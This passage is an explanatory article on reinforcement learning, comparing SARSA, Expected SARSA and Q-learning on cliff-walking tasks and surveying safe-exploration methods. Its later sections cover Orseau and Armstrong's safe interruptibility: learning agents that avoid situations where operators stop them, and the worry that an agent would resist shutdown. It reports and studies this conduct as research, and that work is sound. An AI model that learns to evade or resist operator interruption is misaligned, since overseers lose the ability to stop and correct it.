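The middle row is the best route for an agent that explores at ε = 0.1, beating the top row by about 0.9 reward per episode. Going from the first column to the last, the agent loses about 13.4 in the middle row and 12.1 in the top row, where falls are rarer. The top row reduces the loss by 1.3, but climbing to it and coming down again adds about 2.2. On a much wider grid, the reduction would exceed this extra loss and the top row would be best.

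SARSA's textbook route is therefore slightly more cautious than its assumption about the future warrants. Exploration justifies most of the detour, since either of the upper rows is far better than the edge, but it doesn't justify the last step up from the middle row to the top.

The probable cause is a constant step size, which keeps SARSA's estimates fluctuating. In the ledge example, when the agent moves onto the last ledge position, its next action is worth either 10 or −100, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 24. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate for that move fluctuates around 4.5 with a standard deviation of about 5.5. With a step size of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 14. In the grid, fluctuations of even a few points could easily hide a difference of 0.9.

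The fluctuations also favour routes further from the cliff. If a few lucky crossings make the middle row look too good, the agent goes there and soon corrects the error. But if a few unlucky draws make it look too bad, the agent moves to the top row and then visits the middle row only by accident, so the error lasts. This explanation is based on how the update works, though, and Example 6.6 doesn't state the step size or test other values.

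SARSA doesn't always stay as far from danger as it can. In Zhihan's grid, its route ran one row back from the traps and took only two extra moves. The comparison with the cliff is imperfect because an agent that enters a trap loses 100 points but stays there and has to find its own way out.

Avoiding the traps also left SARSA's agent with little practice at escaping them. After 10,000 episodes, its preferred action in three of the traps still led into another trap. Its returns were usually better than Q-learning's but occasionally dropped sharply, when one slip turned into several. Q-learning's agent fell in more often and had learned to leave every trap by the best exit.

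### Removing the noise from SARSA

If random draws of the next action are what disturbs SARSA, Expected SARSA should do better, because its updates don't use them. Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on the cliff-walking task in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (2009). They ran SARSA, Expected SARSA and Q-learning with ε = 0.1 and constant step sizes from 0.1 to 1. They measured the average return per episode over the first 100 episodes, averaged across 50,000 runs, and over the first 100,000 episodes, averaged across 10 runs.

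Expected SARSA had the highest average return at every step size. In the short period it did best with a step size of 1, which replaces the old estimate entirely with the new one. This works because the agent's choice of moves is the only random part of the task, and Expected SARSA averages over that choice exactly.

Over 100,000 episodes, ordinary SARSA came close to Expected SARSA only at a step size of 0.1, the smallest tested. With large step sizes, it did worse over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100. Its policy improved at first and then deteriorated, which van Seijen and colleagues attribute to SARSA's values diverging. Expected SARSA and Q-learning each had the same long-run average at all step sizes, which indicates that they had settled long before the end.

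These results support the step-size explanation of SARSA's detour but don't prove it, because van Seijen and colleagues report returns, not the routes their agents took. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) reports a later cliff-walking experiment in which standard SARSA worked with larger step sizes. Its performance, like that of standard Q-learning, fell sharply only once the step size exceeded about 1. But SARSA used a different exploration rule in that experiment, one that gives better actions higher probabilities, so the two thresholds aren't directly comparable.

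Q-learning collected more reward in the first 100 episodes with a step size somewhat below 1. This was surprising because its updates also contain no randomness in this task, which should make a step size of 1 best. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that Q-learning begins with routes well clear of the cliff and then shortens them until they follow the edge. The shorter routes are better once the agent has stopped exploring, but worse while it is still exploring. Learning slightly more slowly would therefore keep the agent on the safer routes for more of the first 100 episodes and increase its reward over that period.

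Van Hasselt (2011), in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much noise Expected SARSA removes. At a given next state, the variance of SARSA's next-state value exceeds that of Expected SARSA's by

Σₐ π(a) Q(a)² − (Σₐ π(a) Q(a))²

which is the variance of the next action's value under the agent's policy. For the last ledge position it is 0.95 × 10² + 0.05 × 100² − 4.5² ≈ 575, the square of the standard deviation of 24 given earlier. Expected SARSA gains most where the agent explores a lot and the actions differ greatly in value, which is also where SARSA and Q-learning disagree most about what to do.

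### SARSA is not averse to risk

SARSA's values are plain averages, and it selects whichever action has the highest one. Its detour therefore isn't risk aversion, although it looks like caution. In decision theory, a risk-averse agent gives up some expected reward to make its outcomes less variable, which SARSA never does.

In the ledge example with ε = 0.01, the detour always returns 8. The ledge has a 1.5% chance of losing 100 but returns 8.4 on average. SARSA takes the ledge because its average return is about 0.4 higher. An agent with even a moderate aversion to risk would take the detour.

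Q-learning's values leave out only the risk that comes from the agent's own later exploration. They still include risks from the environment. Suppose the agent never explores, but a wind blows it off the ledge with probability 0.05 on each step. The wind is part of the environment, so Q-learning includes it in the average over next states. Q-learning then values the ledge at −5.7, as SARSA did when the slips came from the agent's own exploration, and the agent takes the detour.

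An off-policy learner can also keep away from a cliff for reasons unrelated to its own future mistakes. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) compares Q-learning and Expected SARSA with G-learning, an off-policy method that penalises highly deterministic policies early in training and relaxes the penalty later. In its version of cliff walking, each step subtracted 1 from the return and a fall subtracted only 5. Expected SARSA quickly learned to avoid the cliff because it was learning the value of its exploring policy. G-learning avoided the cliff even better because its early updates used a target policy that favours routes far from the edge. A longer route alone therefore doesn't show which assumption an agent's values contain.

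### Q-learning does not fail to learn

GlobalSpec's *Q learning vs SARSA reinforcement learning algorithms*, a trade-press article, makes the opposite mistake when it warns that Q-learning may not converge to the best solution because it can fall off the cliff. The falls don't prevent convergence, because the maximum in Q-learning's update leaves out the bad move, just as it left out the loading ramp at the robot's junction.

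*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) correctly notes that the agent falls during learning even though its values reflect the optimal route. In the ledge example, Q-learning's value of 10 is exactly what the agent will earn on the ledge once it stops exploring, but it is off by almost 16 as a forecast of what the agent will earn there while ε is still 0.1.

One can check that exploration causes the losses by changing the exploration rate while keeping the learning rule fixed. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports results for Q-learners on a cliff grid with ε set to 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Performance fell as ε rose, and the agent with no exploration converged to an optimal policy. Whether an agent can do this well without exploring depends on the task. In another environment from the same paper, with a low-reward goal and a high-reward goal,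 some exploration made the agent more likely to find the better one.

Reducing exploration over time has a similar effect. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compares several relatives of Q-learning on a slightly smaller cliff grid, first with ε fixed at 0.1 and then with ε = 1/√n, where n counts the visits to the current cell. The second rule also gives 0.1 on the hundredth visit to a cell, and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Every algorithm earned more reward under the second rule, and the long-run differences between algorithms seen with constant ε almost disappeared.

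Researchers often test Q-learning under the assumption it makes in training, that the agent will act greedily from then on. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* notes that they frequently train the agent with an ε-greedy policy and then evaluate it with ε set to 0. On the textbook grid, an agent that scored about −50 per episode in training would score −13 in such a test, without any further learning.

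## Learning safely while still exploring

SARSA falls less often than Q-learning in cliff walking because its values include the penalties its own random moves will incur. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe reinforcement learning as maximising expected return while also performing reasonably or respecting safety constraints, during learning, after it, or both. SARSA only maximises expected return, so it avoids a risk only when the expected loss from an accident exceeds the reward gained by taking it.

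### How far SARSA's caution goes

In the ledge example with ε = 0.1, the SARSA agent prefers the detour, but a random move at the fork still puts it on the ledge in 5% of episodes. It then falls about 14% of the time. Its falls, and those of a Q-learning agent that heads for the ledge on purpose, depend on the exploration rate:

| ε | SARSA's choice | SARSA's falls per 1,000 episodes | Q-learning's falls per 1,000 episodes |
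|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Detour | 7.1 | 135.5 |
| 0.05 | Detour | 1.8 | 71.3 |
| 0.02 | Detour | 0.3 | 29.4 |
| 0.01 | Ledge | 14.9 | 14.9 |

SARSA falls less often as ε decreases, until ε drops below about 0.012 and the agent switches to the ledge. At ε = 0.01 it falls twice as often as at ε = 0.1. The switch is correct by SARSA's standard, average return, which is now higher on the ledge. SARSA does not help a designer who minds falls more than the penalty of −100 implies.

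The table describes agents that have finished learning. Before that, SARSA can learn about the drop only by falling, so a robot that would be destroyed by its first fall can't learn this way. If all its estimates start at 0, the agent has no reason to prefer stepping forward to stepping off until it has tried them. With a step size of 0.1, one fall lowers the estimate for stepping off from 0 to −10, and it takes 22 falls from the same position to bring it to −90. Each of the other two positions has its own estimate, which the agent has to learn separately.

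SARSA also takes its exploration into account when it learns a route, but it explores the same way everywhere along that route. At the end of the ledge, it may still randomly step off, even when it has accurately estimated that action's value as −100 and has nothing more to learn from trying it. An agent that explored only at the fork could cross the ledge safely and collect 10.

SARSA does not limit the total number of accidents. If ε stays at 0.1, the agent continues to fall indefinitely, at a rate of about 71 falls per 10,000 episodes. Reducing exploration over time makes falls rarer. But if exploration fades slowly enough for the convergence theorem to apply, the agent keeps trying every action, including stepping off the ledge, so the total number of falls still has no limit.

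### Finding the best policy for an exploring agent

Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, make the agent's continued exploration part of the problem it has to solve. Their agent follows its own policy π with probability 1 − ε and a fixed exploration policy π₀ with probability ε. It looks for the π that maximises

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], with every action drawn from (1 − ε)π + επ₀

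If π₀ picks actions uniformly at random, this is ε-greedy exploration. But π₀ can be any policy, and ε can differ from state to state.

Shani and colleagues show that the agent can solve this problem as an ordinary decision process, called the surrogate, in which the noise belongs to the environment. Its rewards and transition probabilities are

r̃(s,a) = (1 − ε) r(s,a) + ε Σ_b π₀(b|s) r(s,b)

p̃(s′|s,a) = (1 − ε) p(s′|s,a) + ε Σ_b π₀(b|s) p(s′|s,b)

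Any policy has the same value in the surrogate as its noisy version has in the original process. When π₀ is uniform, the surrogate is the imaginary environment from the background section, which sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one.

At the last ledge position with ε = 0.1, choosing to step forward in the surrogate is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−45) = 4.5, where −45 is the average result of a random move. Choosing to step off is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−45) = −94.5. In the original process, stepping forward is worth 10 and stepping off is worth −100 once the agent has carried out the action.

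These two kinds of value lead to two algorithms. The "expected" algorithm learns the value of the executed action. It is Expected SARSA with a constant ε and random moves drawn from π₀. John had already proposed this update.

The "surrogate" algorithm learns the value of the action the agent chose before noise was added. Suppose the agent chooses to step forward but a random draw makes it step off. The expected algorithm lowers its estimate for stepping off, while the surrogate algorithm lowers its estimate for choosing to step forward. In its simplest form, the surrogate algorithm is ordinary Q-learning, including the maximum, except that it records the chosen action instead of the executed one. With this one change, the value estimates account for continued exploration instead of assuming flawless future behaviour.

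Both algorithms recommend the same actions because, within any state, each surrogate value equals (1 − ε) times the expected value plus a number that is the same for all actions. At the last ledge position, that number is −4.5.

With the simplest surrogate algorithm, an agent that keeps choosing the same action never updates the values of the others, so Shani and colleagues could not prove that the algorithm converges. Their full version keeps both tables. After a random move, it uses the result to update every action in that state, because the same random move could have replaced any choice. They prove that this version converges, as does the expected algorithm.

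### What happens when the exploration is reduced

A designer will usually want to reduce exploration after training. Shani and colleagues prove that a policy learned for one exploration rate never does worse at a lower rate, as long as π₀ stays the same. In the ledge example, for instance, the SARSA agent does slightly better once it stops exploring.

The improvement isn't always steady, though. In their counterexample, the agent can go to a place worth a certain 0.8 or to one worth 1 where any exploratory move forfeits the reward. At ε = 0.25 the second place is worth only 0.75, so the agent learns to go to the first. The exploration policy always heads for the second. If the designer then lowers ε to 0.1, exploration sometimes takes the agent to the second place, now worth 0.9, and the average rises to 0.81. With exploration switched off completely, the agent always gets 0.8. (These figures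 leave out one step of discounting.)

The cost of learning for an exploring agent depends on L, the most that a single exploratory move can lose if the agent acts optimally afterwards. At the last ledge position the loss is 10 − (−45) = 55. At the fork it is only 10 − 9 = 1, since a random move there leads to 10 or 8. If the agent's value estimates are wrong by δ, its noisy policy falls short of the optimal value by at most

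εL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − ε)γδ/(1 − γ)

More exploration increases the first term but reduces the second, because the agent relies less often on its faulty estimates. With γ = 0.9, L = 1 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 1 + 8.1 = 9.1 at ε = 0.1 and 3 + 6.3 = 9.3 at ε = 0.3. These are worst cases, so they don't show that exploring more would help in a particular task.

Accounting for its own exploration can also keep an agent from reaching its goal, as a version of cliff walking shows. Shani and colleagues divided the grid with a wall, leaving a narrow passage near the cliff, and put the goal on the far side. The agent needed a high exploration rate, 0.3, to get through the passage during learning. But the best policy for an agent that explores that much is to stay on the near side and never reach the goal. They then used their prior knowledge of where mistakes are harmful to lower the rate to 0.1 in the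 passage and the two states around it. This improved the exploration-conscious learners but not ordinary Q-learning.

### Results on games and simulated robots

Shani and colleagues next tested both algorithms with neural networks on five Atari games, chosen because one wrong move can end an episode, as it can beside a cliff. Their baseline was Double DQN, a version of Q-learning for neural networks. The exploration rate was 1% in training and 0.1% in testing.

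| Game | Training: baseline | Training: surrogate | Testing: baseline | Testing: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 350 | 357 | 402 | 392 |
| Fishing Derby | −45 | −8 | −37 | −3 |
| Frostbite | 1,191 | 1,908 | 1,720 | 2,686 |
| Qbert | 13,221 | 14,240 | 15,627 | 16,082 |
| River Raid | 8,602 | 11,476 | 9,049 | 12,846 |

The gains on Frostbite and River Raid are well outside the margins of error in both phases, but the differences on Breakout are not. The expected algorithm gained much less, and on Frostbite it scored 794 in training, below the baseline. Since both algorithms assume the same future behaviour, that assumption can't fully explain the surrogate algorithm's lead.

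They also compared the methods on six simulated robots, adding random noise to continuous actions such as the force on a joint. The baseline was DDPG, which trains one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the surrogate algorithm raised the average return from 2,255 to 3,848 in training and from 2,729 to 4,579 in testing without noise. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it raised the training return from 1,864 to 2,566, but the two methods were about equal in testing. The proof that reducing exploration never lowers performance doesn't cover this kind of noise, but the robots trained with the exploration-conscious method still scored higher once the noise was turned off.

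The test results differ from the ledge example, where Q-learning's choice is better once exploration stops. Both agents in that example have exact values, whereas a neural network has to learn from limited experience. An agent that keeps having accidents gets less experience of the later parts of the task, so assuming that it will keep exploring may help it learn a good policy for later use, even though it will have stopped exploring by then.

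### Assuming a worse future self

An agent can also assume that it will behave worse than it really will. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, imagine that an adversary may take control at the next step with probability κ and choose the worst available action. Their off-policy rule, Q(κ), gives the next state the value

(1 − κ) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) + κ minₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

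Klima and colleagues describe this as comparable to an earlier method of Gaskett's called β-pessimistic Q-learning. Their on-policy rule, Expected SARSA(κ), replaces the maximum with the average under the agent's exploring policy:

(1 − κ) Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) + κ minₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

Both are cases of a more general formula, in which any of several policies σ may be in control at the next step:

V(s′) = Σ_σ p(σ|s′) Σₐ′ σ(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

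Here p(σ|s′) is the probability the agent assigns to each controller σ. Q-learning assigns probability 1 to the greedy policy, while an exploring learner assigns 1 − ε to the greedy policy and ε to a random one. The controllers could also include a faulty motor or an attacker with its own aims.

On the ledge, κ = 0.05 gives the same values as SARSA with ε = 0.1. There are only two actions, so a uniformly random move picks the worse one half the time. SARSA therefore gives the worse action a weight of ε/2 = 0.05, the same weight that κ gives it.

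The match depends on having only two actions. With four actions and ε = 0.2, the κ that matches SARSA's average ranges from 0.05, when three actions tie for best, to 0.15, when three tie for worst. At the delivery robot's junction from earlier, it is about 0.07. So no single κ reproduces SARSA throughout a large task.

A larger κ makes the agent more cautious than its own exploration warrants. With κ = 0.1, the ledge's estimated value drops to −19.8, although an agent exploring at ε = 0.1 would average −5.7 there. The agent's choice stays the same in the original example, because both values favour the detour. But if the detour returned −10, SARSA would correctly take the ledge, while Q(κ) would take the detour and average 4.3 less per episode.

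The advantage of Q(κ) is that the agent stays cautious as exploration decreases. With κ = 0.05, it keeps to the detour even at ε = 0, which lowers its return by 2 per episode. The detour is worthwhile if a cause absent from training, such as a motor fault, will make the agent step off more than about 0.6% of the time at each position.

Klima and colleagues say that their agent can learn to withstand rare events without observing them. This is true of the takeover itself, which need never happen during training. But the agent takes the minimum from its own table, where the entry for stepping off keeps its initial value until the agent tries it. If that value is 0 and stepping forward is worth 10, the agent values the last ledge position at 9.5 when κ = 0.05. It still has to fall to learn about the drop, unless someone supplies the estimate in advance.

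The proof that both rules converge for a fixed κ uses Littman and Szepesvári's general result. For the on-policy rule, it assumes a constant exploration rate. If κ shrinks to zero, Q(κ) converges to the ordinary optimal values.

### Testing the pessimistic rules

Klima and colleagues first repeated the cliff-walking experiment of van Seijen and colleagues with ε and κ both set to 0.1. They used the ordinary grid, a grid where 10% of moves were random, and one where an adversary made 10% of the moves. The pessimistic rules earned the most over the first 100 episodes, especially against the adversary. Over 100,000 episodes, they beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

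Klima and colleagues then trained the learners without attacks and exposed them to attacks afterwards. They set κ to the true probability of an attack at each step, which ranged from 0.1% to 20%. On the cliff grid, the pessimistic rules did about as well as SARSA and Expected SARSA in parts of this range. The researchers attribute this to the grid having few safe, short routes.

A second task, with puddles in place of the cliff, had more possible routes. Two learners controlled one robot, one moving it vertically and the other horizontally. Q(κ) did best at every attack rate. Even with κ = 0.001, it learned a route that was as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. Q-learning values two equally short routes the same, because it assumes that the robot won't slip on either. A very small κ can therefore make an agent safer without lengthening its route.

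The pessimistic rules also outperformed the others in most cases when κ was fixed at 0.1 but the true attack rate was different. A designer may therefore not need an exact estimate of the risk, at least on these small grids.

### An adversary that acts during training

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two related criteria for robots. In the first, an adversary takes over with probability κ at each step, and the agent looks for the policy π that does best against the worst adversary π̄:

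max_π min_π̄ E[r₁ + γr₂ + …], with actions drawn from (1 − κ)π + κπ̄

For a learner with a table, this gives the same values as Q(κ), because the best action for the agent and the worst action for the adversary can be found separately. In the second criterion, the adversary alters every action slightly. If the agent picks a and the adversary picks ā, the robot executes

(1 − κ)a + κā

and the agent again maximises its return against the worst adversary. Suppose a car's controller steers 10° left, the adversary steers 30° right and κ = 0.1. Under the first criterion, the car turns 30° right one time in ten. Under the second, it always turns 6° left. Tessler and colleagues compare the first case to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight.

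The first criterion always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. Under the second, the agent may need to randomise, because an adversary that can predict its action can choose the most damaging adjustment to that action.

Tessler and colleagues trained neural-network controllers for simulated robots and tested them with different robot masses and amounts of random noise. With κ = 0.1, both kinds of robust controller outperformed the ordinary one in most tasks, even without disturbances. They discuss one exception, a pole-balancing task in which the controller trained for sudden takeovers did worse than the ordinary one. They suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not have suited this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

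Another experiment kept the pessimistic values but let only the agent act during training, to avoid the adversary's deliberately bad moves. The controllers trained for constant forces kept most of their improvement. Those trained for sudden takeovers lost theirs, so they needed both the pessimistic values and the experience of being overruled. On a real robot, that experience could cause accidents.

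### Restricting exploration directly

All the methods so far change the values the agent learns but still let it make dangerous exploratory moves. García and Fernández distinguish this approach, which changes what counts as optimal, from methods that change the exploration process using outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

Constraints can be used with either approach. A constrained learner maximises its expected return subject to a limit on some other quantity:

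maximise E[return] subject to E[falls per episode] ≤ d

Suppose the designer of the ledge agent sets d at 0.001, or one fall per 1,000 episodes. At ε = 0.1, even the agent that prefers the detour exceeds this limit, with 7.1 falls per 1,000 episodes. To stay within the limit, it could enter the ledge in at most 0.7% of episodes, so it must also explore less at the fork.

A common way to enforce such a limit is to raise the penalty for a fall until the agent complies, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty. At ε = 0.01, raising the penalty from 100 to 125 makes SARSA take the detour, which reduces its falls from 14.9 to 0.07 per 1,000 episodes. But the agent estimates its rate of falling from its own falls, so it can exceed the limit while it is still learning. A limit on the average also allows an occasional fall after learning has finished.

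A shield is a stricter method that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. On the ledge, a shield that blocks stepping off leaves only one action at each position, so the agent can explore freely at the fork without falling. SARSA and Q-learning then both value the ledge at 10, because the shield has removed the harmful exploratory moves on which their assumptions differ.

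The designer has to build the drop into the shield before the agent learns about it, and the shield gives no protection against dangers the designer overlooked. One alternative is to start from behaviour that is already fairly safe. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández present an algorithm that gradually improves a robust but suboptimal controller. They evaluated it on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management.

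Another option is to let the accidents happen in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Low Probability High Impact Risks* (2019), a thesis from Curtin University, describes a system that deliberately seeks out both dangerous and rewarding actions during simulated training. It estimates each action's reward and danger, along with the uncertainty of both estimates, and uses this information to avoid risks after training. How well this protects the system depends on whether the simulator contains the dangers it will later meet.

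Shielded training can also leave the agent unprepared to work without the shield. If the ledge agent has never stepped off, its estimate for that action is still 0, and SARSA with ε = 0.1 would value the last position at 9.5 instead of the correct 4.5. If the designer then removed the shield and the agent kept exploring, it would head straight for the ledge and have to learn about the drop by falling.

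## Interrupting a learning agent

A shield overrides an agent by a rule the designer fixed beforehand. A human operator can also override the agent, for example by pressing a stop button when it is about to do damage. An agent that is still learning may learn to avoid the situations in which the operator stops it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that SARSA can learn this avoidance and that Q-learning, under certain conditions, ends up without it.

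The opening example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1. The designer set the second reward higher because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. If each trip counts as one job, going outside earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although the designer still wants it to go out.

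Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a compensatory reward after an interruption. In the warehouse, the robot would get a reward of 1 for a trip that the operator cut short. Another remedy is to delete the interrupted trips from the robot's experience, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce a new bias. If the operator steps in whenever the robot starts to drop a fragile box, deleting those trips leaves only the successful ones, and the robot learns that carrying fragile boxes never goes wrong.

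### An interruption as a temporary change of policy

The robot learns to stay indoors because it treats the operator as part of its environment, like the wind in the ledge example. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. During the interruption, the agent follows a policy the operator chose, as if the agent had chosen it itself.

Sutton and Barto imagined an environment that sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one, which treats the agent's exploration as part of the environment. Orseau and Armstrong's method does the reverse, treating the operator's interventions as part of the agent's behaviour. The choice is partly a matter of description, but it affects what a Q-learning agent learns, because the agent's values leave out its own departures from its best policy.

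An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I(s), between 0 and 1, specifies whether state s calls for an interruption, for instance because the operator has sent a stop signal or the robot is on the verge of a cliff.
- The interruption policy π_INT specifies what the agent then does, such as stopping or stepping back.
- The number θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how often the agent obeys.

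The interruption operator combines these with the agent's ordinary policy π, called the base policy:

INT^θ(π)(a|s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

With I(s) = 1 and θ = 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times out of ten and its base policy the rest of the time. The designer can set θ because it measures how often a press of the button takes effect, not how often somebody presses it. The agent needs some presses to fail in order to explore, as explained below, even though a stop button that sometimes fails seems undesirable.

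### What safe interruptibility requires

The optimal policy, π*, earns the most reward if no interruptions occur, while the "int-optimal" policy earns the most given that they will occur. An agent that maximises its actual reward should learn the int-optimal policy, but in the warehouse that policy is to stay indoors.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore judge a learner by what it would do if the interruptions stopped. Let hₜ be everything that has happened up to time t while the agent was learning under interruptions. From that point on, compare the value of the agent's base policy with the value of the optimal policy, both without further interruptions. The base policy is safely interruptible if the gap vanishes:

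V^π*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

This must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some sequence of θ that rises to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time go to zero, which allows occasional lapses. Both policies start from the same history, so the definition doesn't penalise the agent for being in a worse position because of an earlier interruption.

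An agent that has learned the optimal policy and stopped learning meets the definition automatically, because interruptions can't change its base policy. The difficulty arises only if the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

### The two-state counterexample

The int-optimal policy is not safely interruptible in general. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a problem that has two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5:

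- In the first state, action a pays 1 and leads to the second state. Action b pays 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is.
- In the second state, action a also pays 1. An interruption there forces the agent to take b, which pays 0.

Without interruptions, the optimal policy is always to take a. It earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

Now suppose that interruptions in the second state take effect with probability θ. Starting from the first state, the same policy is worth at most

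1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 2 − θ/2

The first term is the reward for entering the second state, and the next is the average reward there. The last is the value of earning 1 at every later step, which is an overestimate because it ignores further interruptions. With θ = 0.5 the total is 1.75, and it falls as θ rises.

An agent that always takes b in the first state earns 0.9 at every step, for a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The operator never interrupts it because it never enters the second state. Always taking b is the int-optimal policy whenever θ is at least 0.5.

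The agent that avoids the second state has predicted its own future correctly. It would have to take b there at least half the time, and it earns more by staying away. But its policy is worth 0.2 less than the optimal one if interruptions stop, and this gap never shrinks, so the policy fails even the weaker version of the definition.

### Why Q-learning passes and SARSA fails

The learners give the two actions in the first state these values when θ = 0.5 and exploration has faded away:

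| Learner | Value of a | Value of b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | a |
| SARSA | At most 1.75 | 1.8 | b |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 | 1.9 | a |

Q-learning correctly records that b yields 0 in the second state. But when it updates the value of entering that state, it uses the highest estimate there, which is the one for a. An interruption changes which action the agent takes, and therefore which entry it updates next, but not the values the table converges to. Q-learning's value for b in the first state is 1.9 because it assumes that the agent will take b once and then always take a.

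SARSA uses the action that the agent actually takes next, and an interruption may have forced that action. Its values settle where

Q(s,a) = r + γ E[θ I(s′) Σₐ′ π_INT(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) + (1 − θ I(s′)) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

In the second state, the interruption always forces the worse action, so SARSA's equation there matches that of Q(κ), the pessimistic rule from the previous section, with θ as the probability that an adversary takes over. SARSA therefore learns values there as if the operator were an adversary.

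SARSA normally reaches the same values as Q-learning when exploration fades slowly enough. That doesn't help here, because θ rises towards 1 while ε falls towards 0. SARSA's value for a then drops to at most 1.5, and the agent has even more reason to avoid the second state.

Orseau and Armstrong repair SARSA with one change and call the result Safe Sarsa. For each update, the learner draws the next action a′ from its base policy, even when an interruption makes it execute a different action. If the operator forces b in the second state, ordinary SARSA uses the value of b in its update, while Safe Sarsa usually uses the value of a. This makes Safe Sarsa an off-policy learner, since its target policy is the uninterrupted policy and its behaviour policy is the interrupted one.

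Safe Sarsa still accounts for its own exploration. In the ledge example with ε fixed at 0.1, it values the ledge at −5.7 and chooses the detour, no matter how often an operator takes control.

An agent on the ledge can also learn to seek interruptions. Suppose a helpful operator takes over on nine steps in ten and always moves the agent forward. The agent now steps off with probability 0.005 per step instead of 0.05, so ordinary SARSA values the ledge at about 8.4 and the agent chooses it over the detour, which is worth 8. If the operator then leaves, the agent will average −5.7 on the ledge until it has relearned its values. Safe Sarsa avoids this because its value estimates never assume the operator's help.

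### Leaving room to explore

An off-policy agent doesn't learn about actions it never takes. If every interruption in the second state took effect, the agent would never take action a there, and its estimate for that action would stay at its initial value. So θ must start below 1 and approach it only gradually.

For ε-greedy learners, Orseau and Armstrong give a suitable schedule in which n counts the visits to a state:

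ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

The constants c and c′ lie between 0 and 1. If the operator calls for an interruption on every visit, the agent makes a random move of its own only when it both ignores the interruption and explores. The probability of both is cc′/n, which shrinks slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action. If the probabilities of exploring and of ignoring an interruption each shrank like 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n², and the agent could expect fewer than two such moves in its entire life.

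With c = c′ = 1, the agent has a 10% chance of ignoring an interruption on its hundredth visit to a state and a 1% chance on its ten-thousandth. If the operator presses the button on each of a million visits, the agent ignores about 2,000 presses and makes about 14 random moves, which few operators of dangerous machinery would accept. The schedule covers the worst case, in which the operator intervenes at every opportunity, so rarer interruptions would allow more exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can approach 1 faster without losing the guarantee.

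Letting exploration fade to zero can also be a weakness. The theorem assumes that the agent always perceives its state correctly, but Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) drop this assumption in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the operator can interrupt the agent in only one of three states, and an adversary makes another state look like that one. A fully greedy agent repeats the action that was right in the interruptible state and gets stuck in a harmful loop where the operator cannot interrupt it. An agent that still makes random moves will eventually escape. Åslund and colleagues conclude that designers must trade the probability of following the optimal policy against the probability of escaping such a loop.

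### An ideal agent that accepts interruptions

Q-learning and Safe Sarsa need a finite set of states, each reachable from every other. Orseau and Armstrong also consider an idealised agent that no computer could run. It works through a list of possible environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its experience, and sometimes explores at random for a while. They prove that, with more frequent exploratory periods, this agent satisfies the weaker version of safe interruptibility in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They present this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

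### A false assumption that serves the operator

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, wrote in its announcement of the paper that a safely interruptible agent should act as though it will never be interrupted again. That assumption is false by design, because interruptions become more reliable as θ rises to 1 over time. Q-learning's assumption about its future becomes true in cliff walking when exploration ends, but here it may never become true.

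The false assumption lowers the agent's reward. In the two-state problem with θ = 0.5, the agent expects 2 from entering the second state but gets at most 1.75, when it could have had 1.8 by staying away. The warehouse robot keeps going out for an average reward of 0.5 per trip, when sorting would give it 0.6. In return, the designer gets a robot that still carries boxes on dry days and still responds to the operator's button.

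Assuming that no interruption will come works poorly if the agent ought to prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that people interrupt every night at 2 a.m. for an hour. It shouldn't resist, but it should arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm. An agent that acts as if no interruption will come might start unloading a lorry at 1.55 a.m. They suggest that scheduled interruptions may require a completely different solution.

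### Before the limit is reached

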